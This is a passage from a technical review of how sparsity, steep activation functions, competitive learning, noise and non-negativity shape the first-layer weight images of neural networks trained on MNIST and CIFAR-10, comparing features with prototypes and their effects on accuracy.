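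Differences in training could also affect the comparison. Bricken and colleagues don't say beside the pictures which algorithm trained the ReLU network. Up to 95% of its neurons could be dead with Adam or RMSProp, but none were with plain gradient descent. Regularisation can matter too, even when the activation function stays the same. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) found that strong weight decay made a linear classifier's weights easier to interpret without reducing its accuracy. The inputs were sorted energy values from another network, not pixels, so the result is only weak evidence about weight images.

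### Dead neurons and lost accuracy

Top-K on its own would also leave many neurons dead. In the networks trained on embeddings, 55% of neurons were dead with plain Top-K, and 18% were dead in the SDMLP without normalisation. A random sample of nine neurons from the plain Top-K network would include five dead ones on average. Bricken and colleagues left dead neurons out of their entropy analysis, so the figure of 1.48 describes only the 45% of plain Top-K neurons that were not dead.

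Neurons often die at the start of training. A few random weight vectors happen to lie closest to the images, so the same neurons are always among the k most active. The other neurons' weights never change, and their weight images remain random speckle. Lowering k gradually avoids this by giving every neuron time to learn, but a neuron can still die later, for example when the learning rate is too low. Under plain gradient descent, its weights then stay as they were when it was last among the k most active. Its weight image could therefore show a faint animal even though no photograph activates the neuron any more.

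Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that keeping very few neurons active also lowers accuracy in ordinary classification, where all the classes are available from the start. Keeping more neurons active (a larger k) generally improved accuracy on a single task but increased forgetting. When they trained a convolutional network together with a Top-K layer near its output, the network matched the ReLU version on CIFAR-10 only if k was at least 250, whether the layer had 1,000 or 10,000 neurons. On a 32 × 32 pixel version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even 2,500 active neurons out of 10,000 were too few.

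When the inputs were fixed pixels or embeddings, the SDMLP was less accurate than an equivalent ReLU network, even with a large k. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation and the missing biases, which keep the weight vectors close to the data even when other weights might separate the classes better. If they are right, the same constraint could make the weights look like photographs and the classifier less accurate. As a remedy, they propose adding neurons rather than reducing the number that are active.

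Subtracting the next-largest activation from the k that Top-K keeps also gave much lower accuracy on a single task than leaving them unchanged, but it gave better results in continual learning. The SDMLP uses this subtraction, so its version of Top-K is probably not the one to choose for an ordinary image classifier.

### A steeper activation function

Krotov and Hopfield started from associative memory, a kind of network that stores patterns and completes partial ones, and used no Top-K rule. In their digit classifier, each stored pattern combines 784 pixel values with ten class values. The network receives an image and fills in the missing class values in a single update.

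If s₁ to s_K are the weighted sums that K stored patterns give for an input, the network's energy is

E = −[F(s₁) + F(s₂) + … + F(s_K)]

where F(s) is sⁿ for positive s and zero otherwise. The update favours class values that lower the energy. Krotov and Hopfield showed that this is nearly equivalent to a classifier with one hidden layer. The pixel part of each stored pattern becomes a neuron's incoming weights, and the class part becomes its outgoing weights. The activation function is the derivative of F, which is proportional to sⁿ⁻¹. An energy power of n = 2 therefore corresponds to ReLU, and n = 30 corresponds to a rectified 29th power. The equivalence requires the pixels to contribute much more to each sum than the ten class values do, which is usually true of images.

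A steep function lets a few neurons dominate because it magnifies small differences between their sums. Suppose one neuron has a sum of 1 and 100 others have sums of 0.8, all with outgoing weights of the same size. Under ReLU, the others together outweigh the strongest neuron by 80 to 1. Under the 29th power, the strongest neuron still outputs 1, but the others each output 0.8²⁹, or about 0.0015, for a total of about 0.15. The table gives the result for the four powers that Krotov and Hopfield tested, along with how close another neuron's sum must be to the strongest neuron's for it to output 90% as much.

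| Energy power n | Activation power | Strongest neuron's share of total output | Sum needed for 90% of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2% | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 19 | 41% | 99.4% |
| 30 | 29 | 87% | 99.6% |

Steepness also affects a neuron's weights directly, because each image's contribution to them is proportional to the slope of the activation function. ReLU has the same slope for every positive sum, so a poorly matching image can contribute as much as a good match. With n = 30, the slope is proportional to s²⁸, so an image whose sum is 80% of another's contributes only 0.2% as much, other things being equal. Each neuron's weights therefore come mostly from the few images it matches best.

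The original motive was to increase storage capacity. By Krotov and Hopfield's formula, a network with 784 units can recall about 59 random patterns without error when n = 2 and about 15,000 when n = 3, because the other patterns interfere less with the right one when n is higher. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) points out, for the standard model, that such capacity figures depend on the patterns being random and independent. Digits are neither, so the formula explains why capacity rises with n better than it predicts how many digits a trained classifier can store.

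With a rectified power, each neuron's output depends only on its own sum, not on other neurons' sums as in Top-K. Many neurons still have small positive outputs, but these change the class scores so little that the effect resembles Top-K with a small k.

### From features to prototypes

Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on MNIST for 3,000 passes through the data, starting from random weights. For each of the four powers, they displayed the weights of 25 randomly selected neurons as images. With n = 2 and n = 3, the images show features, which are patterns that could help to recognise several digits, and none looks like a digit itself. With n = 20, many look like digits with margins of nearly zero weight around the strokes. Strokes vary in thickness, so a pixel in the margin may or may not contain ink, but its near-zero weight means that this makes little difference.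 With n = 30, most of the images show either whole digits, which Krotov and Hopfield call prototypes, or large parts of digits, and only a few show features.

All four sets of pictures use the same colours for the same values, so the display didn't cause this change. The contrast between n = 2 and n = 30 is therefore safer to judge by eye than the contrast between the SDMLP and the ReLU network.

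The outgoing weights also changed. By the end of training, most were close to +1 or −1, and Krotov and Hopfield counted a weight near +1 as a vote for that class. Most neurons voted for three to five classes at small n, but more than 40% voted for only one at n = 30. This evidence is helpful because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a digit in a picture.

Krotov and Hopfield also counted how many neurons contributed strongly to each decision. For each test image, they found the neuron that contributed most and counted the others that contributed more than 90% as much. At small n there were often many, but at n = 30 more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images had none.

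The change had little effect on accuracy. In their 2017 follow-up, Krotov and Hopfield report test errors of 1.51% for n = 2, 1.44% for n = 3, 1.61% for n = 20 and 1.80% for n = 30. The best and worst results differ by 36 images out of 10,000, and each figure comes from a single network. Random variation between test sets alone would give each error rate a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. The results show that networks with features and networks with prototypes can both classify MNIST well, but they do not establish which value of n is best.

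### What else changed with n

The four networks were trained differently, because Krotov and Hopfield chose the other settings separately for each power. Two of these settings, the exponent in the loss and a parameter they call temperature, could affect the weight images.

The loss adds up the differences between the network's outputs c and their targets t, each raised to the power 2m. Krotov and Hopfield used m = 2, 3 or 4 for small n, but values around 30 worked better for n = 20 and n = 30. An output's influence on the weights is proportional to (c − t)²ᵐ⁻¹, so an error of 1.5 counts 3.4 times as much as an error of 1 when m = 2, and about 25 billion times as much when m = 30. In the networks with prototypes, a few badly classified digits could therefore dominate each change to the weights. A sum of fewer images tends to be easier to recognise, so the loss might have helped to produce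 the prototypes.

Temperature sets how large a weighted sum must be to affect the output. The network divides the nth power of each neuron's sum by Tⁿ, so the output depends on the ratio of the sum to T, raised to the power n. For large n, T stayed between 500 and 700. With T = 600 and n = 30, a sum of 600 becomes 1 and a sum of 500 becomes 0.004. Since neither pixels nor weights exceed 1 in magnitude, a neuron needs about 600 pixels, including background pixels, to reach a sum of 600. A neuron with weights for only one short stroke would have almost no effect. For small n, T fell to between 30 and 100 early in training, so a pattern covering a small part of the image could be enough to affect the output.

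The high temperature at n = 30 is therefore a plausible reason for weight images that cover a whole digit. Its effect may not be fully separable from that of n, because a steep function needs a suitable temperature to produce useful outputs. The effect of the loss exponent would be easier to separate, because one could train networks with n = 2 and n = 30 at the same m and draw the weights of both, although one network would probably be less accurate than it could be.

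In all four networks, Krotov and Hopfield also rescaled each update so that the largest weight change was the same for every neuron. Without this, a weakly driven neuron with a steep activation function would have a tiny gradient and hardly learn. The rescaling kept such neurons learning, much as gradually lowering k does in the SDMLP. Standard training doesn't include this rescaling, so adding only a 29th power to it might leave many neurons with random speckle instead of prototypes.

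Krotov and Hopfield's networks had negative weights and still produced whole digits, so prototypes don't require non-negative weights, at least on MNIST. But both their study and the SDMLP study used hidden neurons without biases and limited the size of the weights, so neither shows that prototypes appear when a few neurons dominate without these restrictions.

### Whether the prototypes predict behaviour

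A network with digit-like weights could still respond to images in ways the weights don't suggest. In the follow-up, Krotov and Hopfield tested this by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step until the network classified the image as a chosen digit. To a person, the resulting images looked like speckle when n was 2 or 3 and like handwritten digits when n was 20 or 30.

One reason is that, in a one-hidden-layer network, the pixels change in the direction of a weighted sum of the neurons' weight images. If one neuron dominates the sum, the image moves towards that neuron's prototype, but if many contribute, the sum mixes their features and may not resemble anything recognisable. The optimised digits therefore support using the weight images as a guide to what the n = 30 network responds to.

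The n = 2 network had an average confidence of 98.5% on the speckled images made with it. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks averaged about 10% on the same images, no better than guessing among ten classes. All four networks recognised the digit-like images made with n = 30. In another test, Krotov and Hopfield altered real digits just enough for the n = 2 or n = 3 network to misclassify them, and the n = 30 network still classified 97% of them correctly.

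Krotov and Hopfield also tried replacing ReLU with higher powers in standard neural networks. These networks were more robust to altered images than ReLU networks, but less robust than those with the full associative-memory update. Krotov and Hopfield concluded that other aspects of the training algorithm matter too. Their comparison concerned altered images rather than weight images, but it is a reason not to attribute the prototypes to the activation function alone.

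*Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025), a later study of a related model, provides a more direct test. It describes a network that learned 1,000 weight vectors from MNIST, each with a soft label (a set of class probabilities). The network's answer for an image can be predicted from the label of the nearest weight vector. These predictions matched the network's answer on 98% of images. The match was about 99% on images the network classified correctly but only about 70% on its mistakes, so the weight images are a much less reliable guide to the network's errors than to its correct answers.

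Prototypes can also appear in an associative memory without being learned as weights. *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models* (2026) examines recall in a network that stores images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures. Starting from a picture of an ankle boot, the network settled on the original picture, a general boot, a general shoe or a blank image, depending on the sharpness of its activation function and the size of the groups of related images. Although these are states reached during recall rather than the weights of a trained classifier, they suggest that "feature or prototype" is too simple a choice, since a prototype can be more or less general.

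### Top-K inside convolutional networks

Work on convolutional networks has mostly used Top-K for other purposes and in other layers. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Top-K makes a classifier rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture. Each channel passes on only its strongest responses across the image. Channels do not compete with each other, so all of them can remain active for every image, whereas most neurons in the SDMLP are inactive for a given image.

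Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, with and without a Top-K layer that kept only the strongest 20% of responses. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on versions whose texture they had replaced with the style of an unrelated image. On the restyled photographs, Top-K raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% for one set of classes and from 52.4% to 59.7% for the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly, from 87.8% to 89.4% and from 81.3% to 83.4%. So moderate sparsity needn't reduce accuracy, although the extreme sparsity of the SDMLP did.

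They also replaced all the surviving responses in a channel with their average, which kept the positions of the strong responses but removed the differences in their strength. Accuracy on the restyled photographs was 56.8% and 53.1%, at or above that of the ordinary networks, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 84.9% and 75.5%. Much of the useful information about shape therefore seems to lie in where a channel responds strongly. A filter's weight image shows which pattern the filter responds to, but not where in a photograph it responds.

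The Top-K layer came after the second block of ResNet-18, so it received the outputs of earlier layers, not pixels. Training with it could still change the first-layer filters indirectly, but Li and colleagues' evidence is about accuracy and the information in later layers. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), a study of how vision models group parts into wholes, uses the same kind of Top-K, and its code keeps 10% of the positions in each channel by default. There is no obvious reason for competition among positions to turn a first-layer filter into a prototype, since the filter still has to respond to small patches from all over the image.

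## Experiments that learn the first layer without labels

Some of the clearest images of first-layer weights come from networks that learned those weights without labels. These networks learn to reconstruct images or sort them into groups, so their results apply only partly to classifiers. A reconstruction network has to preserve everything in the image, including the background, whereas a classifier can ignore whatever doesn't help separate the classes. But several of these experiments vary the number of active neurons, or the method that keeps neurons inactive, on the same images, which allows some comparisons that the work on classifiers lacks.

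### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes each image as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set. In their 1996 study, Olshausen and Field approximated an image patch x by

x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a_Kφ_K

where each φ is a learned pattern the size of the patch and each a is the activity of one pattern for this patch. Training minimises

E = |x − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a_Kφ_K)|² + λ × [S(a₁) + S(a₂) + … + S(a_K)]

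apart from a scaling constant inside S. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part puts a price on activity, and λ sets how high the price is.

If S(a) is the absolute value |a|, the second part is the L1 penalty, which favours concentrated activity. Activities of 1 and 0 give a total penalty of 1, while two activities of 0.71 give 1.42, although the squares add up to about 1 in both cases. Olshausen and Field tried this penalty and two others, with similar results. Their published patterns came from one of the other two, S(a) = log(1 + a²).

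Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the patterns fixed and finds the activities that minimise E for each patch. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns this way on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They took the patches from ten approximately whitened photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest.

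Nearly all the resulting patterns were local and striped, like Gabor filters. They were about 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the striped receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel mapped in simple cells. The learned patterns also gave sparser activities than random ones under the same penalty. The excess kurtosis of the activities was 20 after training and 7 before.

The stripes depend on the training images as well as the penalty on activity. Olshausen and Field also trained the method on artificial images built from a few single pixels, a few gratings covering the whole patch, or a few Gabor patterns. In each case it recovered the components they had used, including the gratings, which aren't local. Sparse coding finds parts that can describe each training image using only a few at a time, and in photographs of nature those parts are mostly short pieces of edge.

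Gabor-like patterns do not prove that a network learned under a sparsity penalty. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) notes that predictive coding, a different approach to learning receptive fields, also yields fields qualitatively similar to biological ones.

The patterns in sparse coding are output weights, because the reconstruction adds them up, but they also supply the weighted sums φ · x that drive the activities. Bricken and colleagues point out in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that if the patterns are orthogonal and activities can't be negative, the best activity under the L1 penalty is found by subtracting a threshold that depends on λ from the weighted sum, then applying a ReLU. Each pattern then behaves like an ordinary ReLU neuron with a negative bias.

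When patterns overlap, a pattern's weighted sum alone no longer determines its activity. Suppose the two patterns are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the patch is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2. The weighted sums are 1 and 0.8, but the activities that minimise E are 0.9 and 0. The second pattern is inactive because the first accounts for the patch. Under Top-K with k = 2, both would be active.

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined this effect for sets with more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. Such patterns must overlap, so the response to an image is not purely linear. To see how much this matters for the pictures, they had already mapped some of the units in the 1996 network as a physiologist would, by showing a single bright pixel at every position. The mapped fields looked very similar to the patterns, and Olshausen and Field attribute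 the main difference to units becoming more selective as activity becomes sparser. The weights were therefore a good guide to responses to small spots, but the mapping didn't test how well they predict responses to whole photographs, where many patterns compete.

### Fewer active neurons and larger patterns

The k-sparse autoencoder replaces the penalty with plain Top-K, which keeps only the k largest activations. To reconstruct the image, it multiplies each kept value by that neuron's weights and adds up the results. The same weights serve for input and output, so a neuron's weight image shows both the pattern that activates it and the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. Apart from the Top-K selection, the network is linear.

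Makhzani and Frey trained this network on MNIST with 1,000 neurons and several values of k. The type of network, the number of neurons and the images stayed the same, so this comparison comes closer than the classifier studies to testing sparsity alone. The weight images showed very local features at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40. At k = 10, the features covered so much of the digit that they no longer divided it into parts.

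The number of neurons left active limits how small the features can be. Suppose a digit has 150 bright pixels. If 100 neurons reconstruct it, each needs to account for only one or two pixels, although in practice their features overlap. If ten neurons reconstruct it, each needs to account for about 15. With a single active neuron, the best pattern is a typical whole digit, as in k-means. Sparser activity therefore moves the weights from features towards prototypes, as a steeper activation function did in Krotov and Hopfield's classifiers.

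Greater sparsity made the weights look more like digits, which may make them easier to name, but it didn't simply make the parts more readable. Someone who wants to know which strokes make up a digit would learn more from the weights at k = 40 than from those at k = 10.

Makhzani and Frey measured how useful the features were by freezing them and training a linear classifier on the neurons' outputs. They did the same with 4,000 neurons for NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. A linear classifier trained on raw pixels had an error rate of 7.2% on MNIST and 23% on NORB.

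| Images | k in training | Share of neurons active | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 4% | 1.54% |
| MNIST | 25 | 2.5% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 10 | 1% | 2.10% |
| NORB | 200 | 5% | 10.4% |
| NORB | 150 | 3.75% | 8.6% |
| NORB | 75 | 1.9% | 9.5% |

On both data sets, the middle value of k gave the lowest error. On MNIST, k = 40 misclassified only 19 more of the 10,000 test images than k = 25, but k = 10 misclassified 75 more. Makhzani and Frey do not report an error rate for k = 100. They consider the local features learned at that setting too primitive for a linear classifier to combine, though possibly useful as the first layer of a deep network.

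Makhzani and Frey found that the classifier worked slightly better with more active neurons than were used to train the weights. Their best MNIST result came from weights trained with k = 25 and features that kept the 75 largest values. A layer can therefore learn its weights under strong competition and then operate under weaker competition, which leaves the weight images unchanged.

The weights depend on the size and type of the images as well as on k. When Makhzani and Frey trained 1,000 neurons with k = 50 on whitened 8 × 8 patches from CIFAR-10 photographs, the weights became local Gabor filters. The SDMLP, trained on whole CIFAR-10 photographs with 1% of its neurons active, learned weights that looked like animals. An 8 × 8 patch rarely contains a whole animal, so no neuron trained on such patches could have learned one.

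Makhzani and Frey also give a condition under which the weighted sums alone identify the right neurons. Suppose an image is exactly a sum of k weight vectors of length one, with strengths from z₁ (the largest) down to z_k (the smallest), and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two weight vectors in the layer. Then the k largest weighted sums belong to the correct neurons if

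kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

With ten equally strong neurons, the guarantee requires that no two weight vectors in the layer have a similarity above 0.05. This is hard to meet with 1,000 neurons that all learn strokes. If the condition fails, the selection may still be right, but it is no longer guaranteed, and a neuron could activate because the image resembles another neuron's weights.

### Neurons that compete for images

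Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, used competition to decide which neurons learn from an image. They wanted a learning rule more plausible for a brain than backpropagation, the usual way of computing how each weight affects the error. Their rule is local because each weight's change depends only on its own pixel and neuron, apart from a general inhibition among the neurons.

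The original form of the rule simulates the inhibition until the neurons' activities settle, which is slow. The experiments used a faster approximation:

1. Compute every hidden neuron's weighted sum for an image and rank the neurons.
2. Move the weights of the top-ranked neuron towards the image.
3. Move the weights of one lower-ranked neuron, for example the second, away from the image by a smaller amount.
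4. Leave all other neurons unchanged.
5. Average the changes over a batch of 100 images and apply them.
6. After 100 passes through the data, freeze these weights and train the output layer with labels.

In its simplest form, the change to a neuron's weights is

Δw = ε g × [x − (w · x) w]

where ε is the learning rate and g is 1 for the top neuron, −Δ for the neuron that moves away and 0 for the rest. Δ was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The term (w · x) w keeps the weight vector close to a fixed length.

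For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, 0) and the image is (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is 0.6, so the bracket is (0.6 − 0.6, 0.8 − 0) = (0, 0.8). With ε = 0.1, the weights become (1, 0.08) if the neuron ranks first. If it is instead the neuron that moves away from the image, with Δ = 0.4, they become (1, −0.032). The rule can therefore produce negative weights from images with no negative pixels.

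The rule that Krotov and Hopfield actually used fixes the sum of the fourth powers of the weights instead of the squares, and ranks the neurons using the cube of each weight. A weight of 0.5 therefore counts 125 times as much as a weight of 0.1 in the competition, but only five times as much in the finished classifier, which uses ordinary weighted sums. As a result, the strongest areas of a weight image almost entirely determined which images shaped it.

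The resulting MNIST weights were smooth and were not copies of training images, though some resembled digits. Among the 20 randomly chosen neurons in the published figure, the largest positive weight was 0.585 and the largest negative one was −0.48, so the neurons detect both missing and present ink. Krotov and Hopfield also point out a slanted line and a corner among the weights, and a neuron whose activity counts as evidence for 7 and against 0. They describe the CIFAR-10 weights as a mixture of features and prototypes, with smoothly varying colour, even though the network had no information about which pixels were neighbours.

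Krotov and Hopfield compared these networks with conventional ones that also had 2,000 hidden neurons but trained both layers with labels.

| Images | Training error, competing neurons | Test error, competing neurons | Test error, trained with labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.41% | 1.52% | about 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.95% | 49.25% | 44.74% |

On MNIST, then, the network with readable weights was as accurate as the other network. On CIFAR-10 it was 4.5 percentage points less accurate, and both networks were poor classifiers. These error rates are now mainly of historical interest. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) reports 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with unsupervised local rules, and *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) comes close to the accuracy of backpropagation on the same dataset with convolutional networks that add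 a global signal to a local rule. Both results are accuracies of networks with several layers, so we can't infer from them whether the first-layer weights became easier to read.

The equal MNIST scores also depended on the output stage. Krotov and Hopfield used a rectified power of 4.5 as the activation function in the network with competing neurons, after finding that both lower and higher powers increased the error. The first-layer weights were frozen, so the pictures of them were identical for every power. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2020) retrained the competing neurons with the original code and 3,000 hidden neurons in *Brain-like approaches to unsupervised learning of hidden representations*. With a standard linear classifier on top, the error was 2.6%.

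Learning in this network is sparse, because only two neurons change their weights for each image during the first stage. Activity in the finished classifier need not be sparse, because there is no Top-K rule and every neuron with a positive sum contributes, although the steep activation function makes neurons with small sums count for less. The smooth weights are therefore evidence about competition during learning, which a network can have without being sparse when it classifies.

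### Speckle and the border of the image

The conventionally trained networks had speckled weights on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, almost every neuron that Krotov and Hopfield displayed from these networks also had large weights near the border of the image, where the pixels are black in nearly all the digits. The only border pixels without large weights were those that are black in all 60,000 training images. The competing neurons had weights of zero around the border.

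Krotov and Hopfield consider zero weights more natural for border pixels, because these pixels carry almost no information about the digit. They add that someone could exploit the large weights to fool the network by lighting up border pixels that normally stay dark.

The learning rule explains the clean border. For a black pixel, x is zero, so the change to its weight is −ε g (w · x) w. Each time the neuron ranks first with a positive sum, the weight shrinks in proportion to its size, so its random starting value fades unless the pixel is bright in other images. This acts like weight decay, except that it applies only when the neuron learns.

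The large border weights in the conventional network may come from its optimiser. Krotov and Hopfield say they trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, but their settings for the CIFAR-10 baseline specify Adam. If they also used Adam for the MNIST baseline, its tendency to give large weights to rarely lit pixels would explain both the border weights and the exception for pixels that are never lit.

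The two networks differed in their use of labels, their optimiser, whether their weights had a fixed length and whether initial noise could fade. The contrast between smooth and speckled pictures therefore doesn't show that labels make weights unreadable. A conventional network with weight decay would be a fairer comparison, but Krotov and Hopfield don't report one.

Smooth weights can also miss information that a classifier needs. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) trained 2,000 hidden neurons with a local rule that allows only non-negative weights. Each active neuron learns from what remains of the image after the combined reconstruction of all the neurons is subtracted. With one hidden layer, the network was slightly less accurate than Krotov and Hopfield's network and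 a network trained by backpropagation. A small gap remained even when the output layer was trained by backpropagation.

Inoue and colleagues attribute the gap to the edges of the digits' strokes. Correlation-based rules strengthen the weights of pixels that are often bright together, which lie in the middle of strokes. The pixels that best distinguish digits tend to lie at the edges, where some images have ink and others don't. If this is right, weights that look like a typical digit emphasise the pixels that digits share, and less recognisable weights may be better for telling digits apart.

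### Noise instead of a sparsity rule

A network can also become sparse without a penalty or a limit on the number of active neurons. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each image and trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to reproduce the clean version. As they increased the noise, fewer neurons were active for each image.

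They derived three effects of the noise on the training loss, each of which rewards the network for a different change:

- Neurons should be inactive most of the time, because an inactive neuron passes on little noise.
- Each neuron's weighted sum should be far from zero, so that noise rarely switches the neuron on or off.
- Neurons should respond to different things, because the errors of two active neurons with similar weights tend to add up.

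The first two effects follow from how ReLU treats noise. The table gives the results for one neuron when the noise in its weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1.

| Sum without noise | Output without noise | Average increase in output due to noise | Average squared error due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.96 |

The neuron blocks nearly all the noise when its sum is −2 and passes on nearly all of it when its sum is 2, so it should be active only if its contribution to the reconstruction outweighs the noise it adds. When the sum is zero, ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, which raises the average output. Enlarging the neuron's weights doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise in the sum as much as the signal.

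As predicted, the biases of the trained neurons became negative and converged on almost the same value, and their weight vectors converged on almost the same length. Roughly the same number of neurons was then active for each image, as under Top-K, although no rule imposed this. A network with one shared bias performed almost identically. A weight image doesn't show the bias, so a viewer can't see what keeps these neurons inactive.

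When Bricken and colleagues trained networks on whole CIFAR-10 photographs, Gabor-like and centre-surround patterns appeared in the weights. They were clearest at noise levels (σ) of 0.3 to 1.5 and became clearer with longer training, up to 19,000 passes through the data. Earlier studies had found Gabor-like weights in networks trained to remove noise from MNIST digits, but photographs are a better test because neurons trained on digits might simply detect the strokes that make up the digits.

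Bricken and colleagues suggest that centre-surround patterns are less sensitive to noise because they cover a smaller part of the image. They compare the patterns with biological receptive fields only by eye. Their main figure shows the 125 neurons that responded most strongly to one noisy photograph of a car, so it may show more structured weights than a random sample would. They also tried to quantify how specialised the weights are, but the random-looking weights of the network trained without noise scored better on standard measures such as cosine similarity.

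### When sparse networks don't have readable weights

Bricken and colleagues compared noise with an L1 penalty on the same photographs. With the penalty, the weights developed Gabor patterns and textures but no centre-surround patterns. The Gabor patterns and textures appeared only when they also fixed the length of every weight vector at one, although the network became sparse even without that constraint.

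Fixed lengths prevent training from lowering the L1 penalty without improving the patterns. Otherwise, a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias could shrink while its output weights grew to match, which would lower the penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged. Sparse coding needs a similar safeguard. Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each pattern during training, and *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) uses patterns of length one.

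Bricken and colleagues trained Top-K autoencoders without fixed lengths, using 10,000 neurons and k between 3 and 3,000. The most active neurons had large, nearly uniform weights, which looked completely white in the pictures, and many other neurons were dead. In a random sample of 625 neurons, some had memorised particular training photographs, and cars, planes, dogs and frogs were visible in their weights.

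These memorised photographs help to interpret the SDMLP, whose pictures also showed animals. The autoencoders used no labels and didn't fix the length of the weights, so a Top-K network can develop recognisable objects without either. But the network relied mostly on the white neurons, which were unreadable, so a viewer who saw only the frogs and cars would get the wrong impression of it. Bricken and colleagues' poster on the study says Top-K produces Gabor patterns and no centre-surround ones, which doesn't match the white neurons and memorised photographs in the paper's appendix.

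GELU and ELU are smoother relatives of ReLU that give small negative outputs for some or all negative sums. When Bricken and colleagues trained networks with noise, both functions generally led to sparse activity, if outputs very close to zero count as inactive. GELU networks trained on CIFAR-10 pixels were less sparse than ReLU networks but also developed Gabor-like and centre-surround weights.

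The results for sigmoid and tanh are less consistent. The paper's main text reports that neither function produced sparsity, and explains that both are flat at two ends. Noise in the sum has little effect on the output when the sum is very negative or very positive, so a neuron can limit the effect of noise by being either fully on or off. But an appendix reports that sigmoid networks did become sparser with more noise on CIFAR-10 pixels, though less so than ReLU or GELU networks. The sigmoid networks' weights still didn't develop the biological patterns.

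The sigmoid networks and the L1 networks without fixed weight lengths both had sparse activity but did not produce the expected weight images. Sparse activity is therefore not enough to produce those images, at least in networks trained to reconstruct their input. It is less clear what the successful versions have in common, but in most of them either a rule or the noise itself also controls the size of the weights.

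All the published weight images from noise training come from networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. Bricken and colleagues also trained classifiers with noise, but they report only sparsity and accuracy. These classifiers used CIFAR-10 embeddings, which have no pixel positions, so their weights can't be drawn as images. In an ordinary classifier, 66% of the neurons were active on average. Training with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3, then removing the noise, lowered this to 55% and 45%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.3%.

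The link between noise and sparsity was weaker for classification than for reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues suggest that interference between neurons does less harm in a classifier because it only has to separate ten classes, which might also put less pressure on neurons to specialise. Noise lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 pixels from 82% to about 62%, even though the last 2,000 passes through the data were free of noise.

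### Non-negative weights and parts of digits

Non-negative weights are another possible reason for the SDMLP's clear pictures. In autoencoders, such weights have tended to produce small parts rather than whole objects. In *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, Ayinde and Zurada (2018) trained autoencoders with 196 sigmoid neurons on MNIST and penalised negative weights. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learned large parts of digits or blurred versions of them. With the penalty, the weight images showed tiny strokes and dots. Ayinde and Zurada drew both networks' weights on the same scale, with zero as mid-grey, so the display doesn't account for the difference.

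When a network can only add patterns together to reconstruct an image, no pattern can remove ink that another wrongly adds. Small patterns that fit many digits therefore work better than large ones, because they are less likely to add ink that the image lacks. The SDMLP doesn't reconstruct its input, so its weights don't need to match an image closely.

The penalty had little effect on accuracy. Ayinde and Zurada initialized a deeper classifier with the trained weights. After further training with labels, the classifier's accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 97.7% for the version initialized from the ordinary sparse autoencoder. The penalty also made the neurons' activity sparser, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of non-negative weights from that of sparse activity.

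*Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) had found a similar shift towards local weights with a weaker form of the penalty. However, non-negativity doesn't guarantee local weights. *Learning a Deep Part-based Representation by Preserving Data Distribution* (2020) includes a method whose weights are all non-negative but much less sparse than those of the non-negative autoencoders in the same paper.

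### Different learning rules on the same images

Ravichandran and colleagues compared four unsupervised methods on MNIST, each with 3,000 hidden neurons and the same linear classifier on top. The methods were their own Bayesian Confidence Propagating Neural Network (BCPNN), Krotov and Hopfield's rule, an autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty on activity, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns the probabilities of different images and can generate new ones.

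| Method | Weight images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Krotov and Hopfield's rule | Patterns resembling whole digits | 97.4% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | Small local patterns | 97.7% |
| Autoencoder | Small local patterns | 97.8% |
| BCPNN | Lines and strokes within a limited area | 98.3% |

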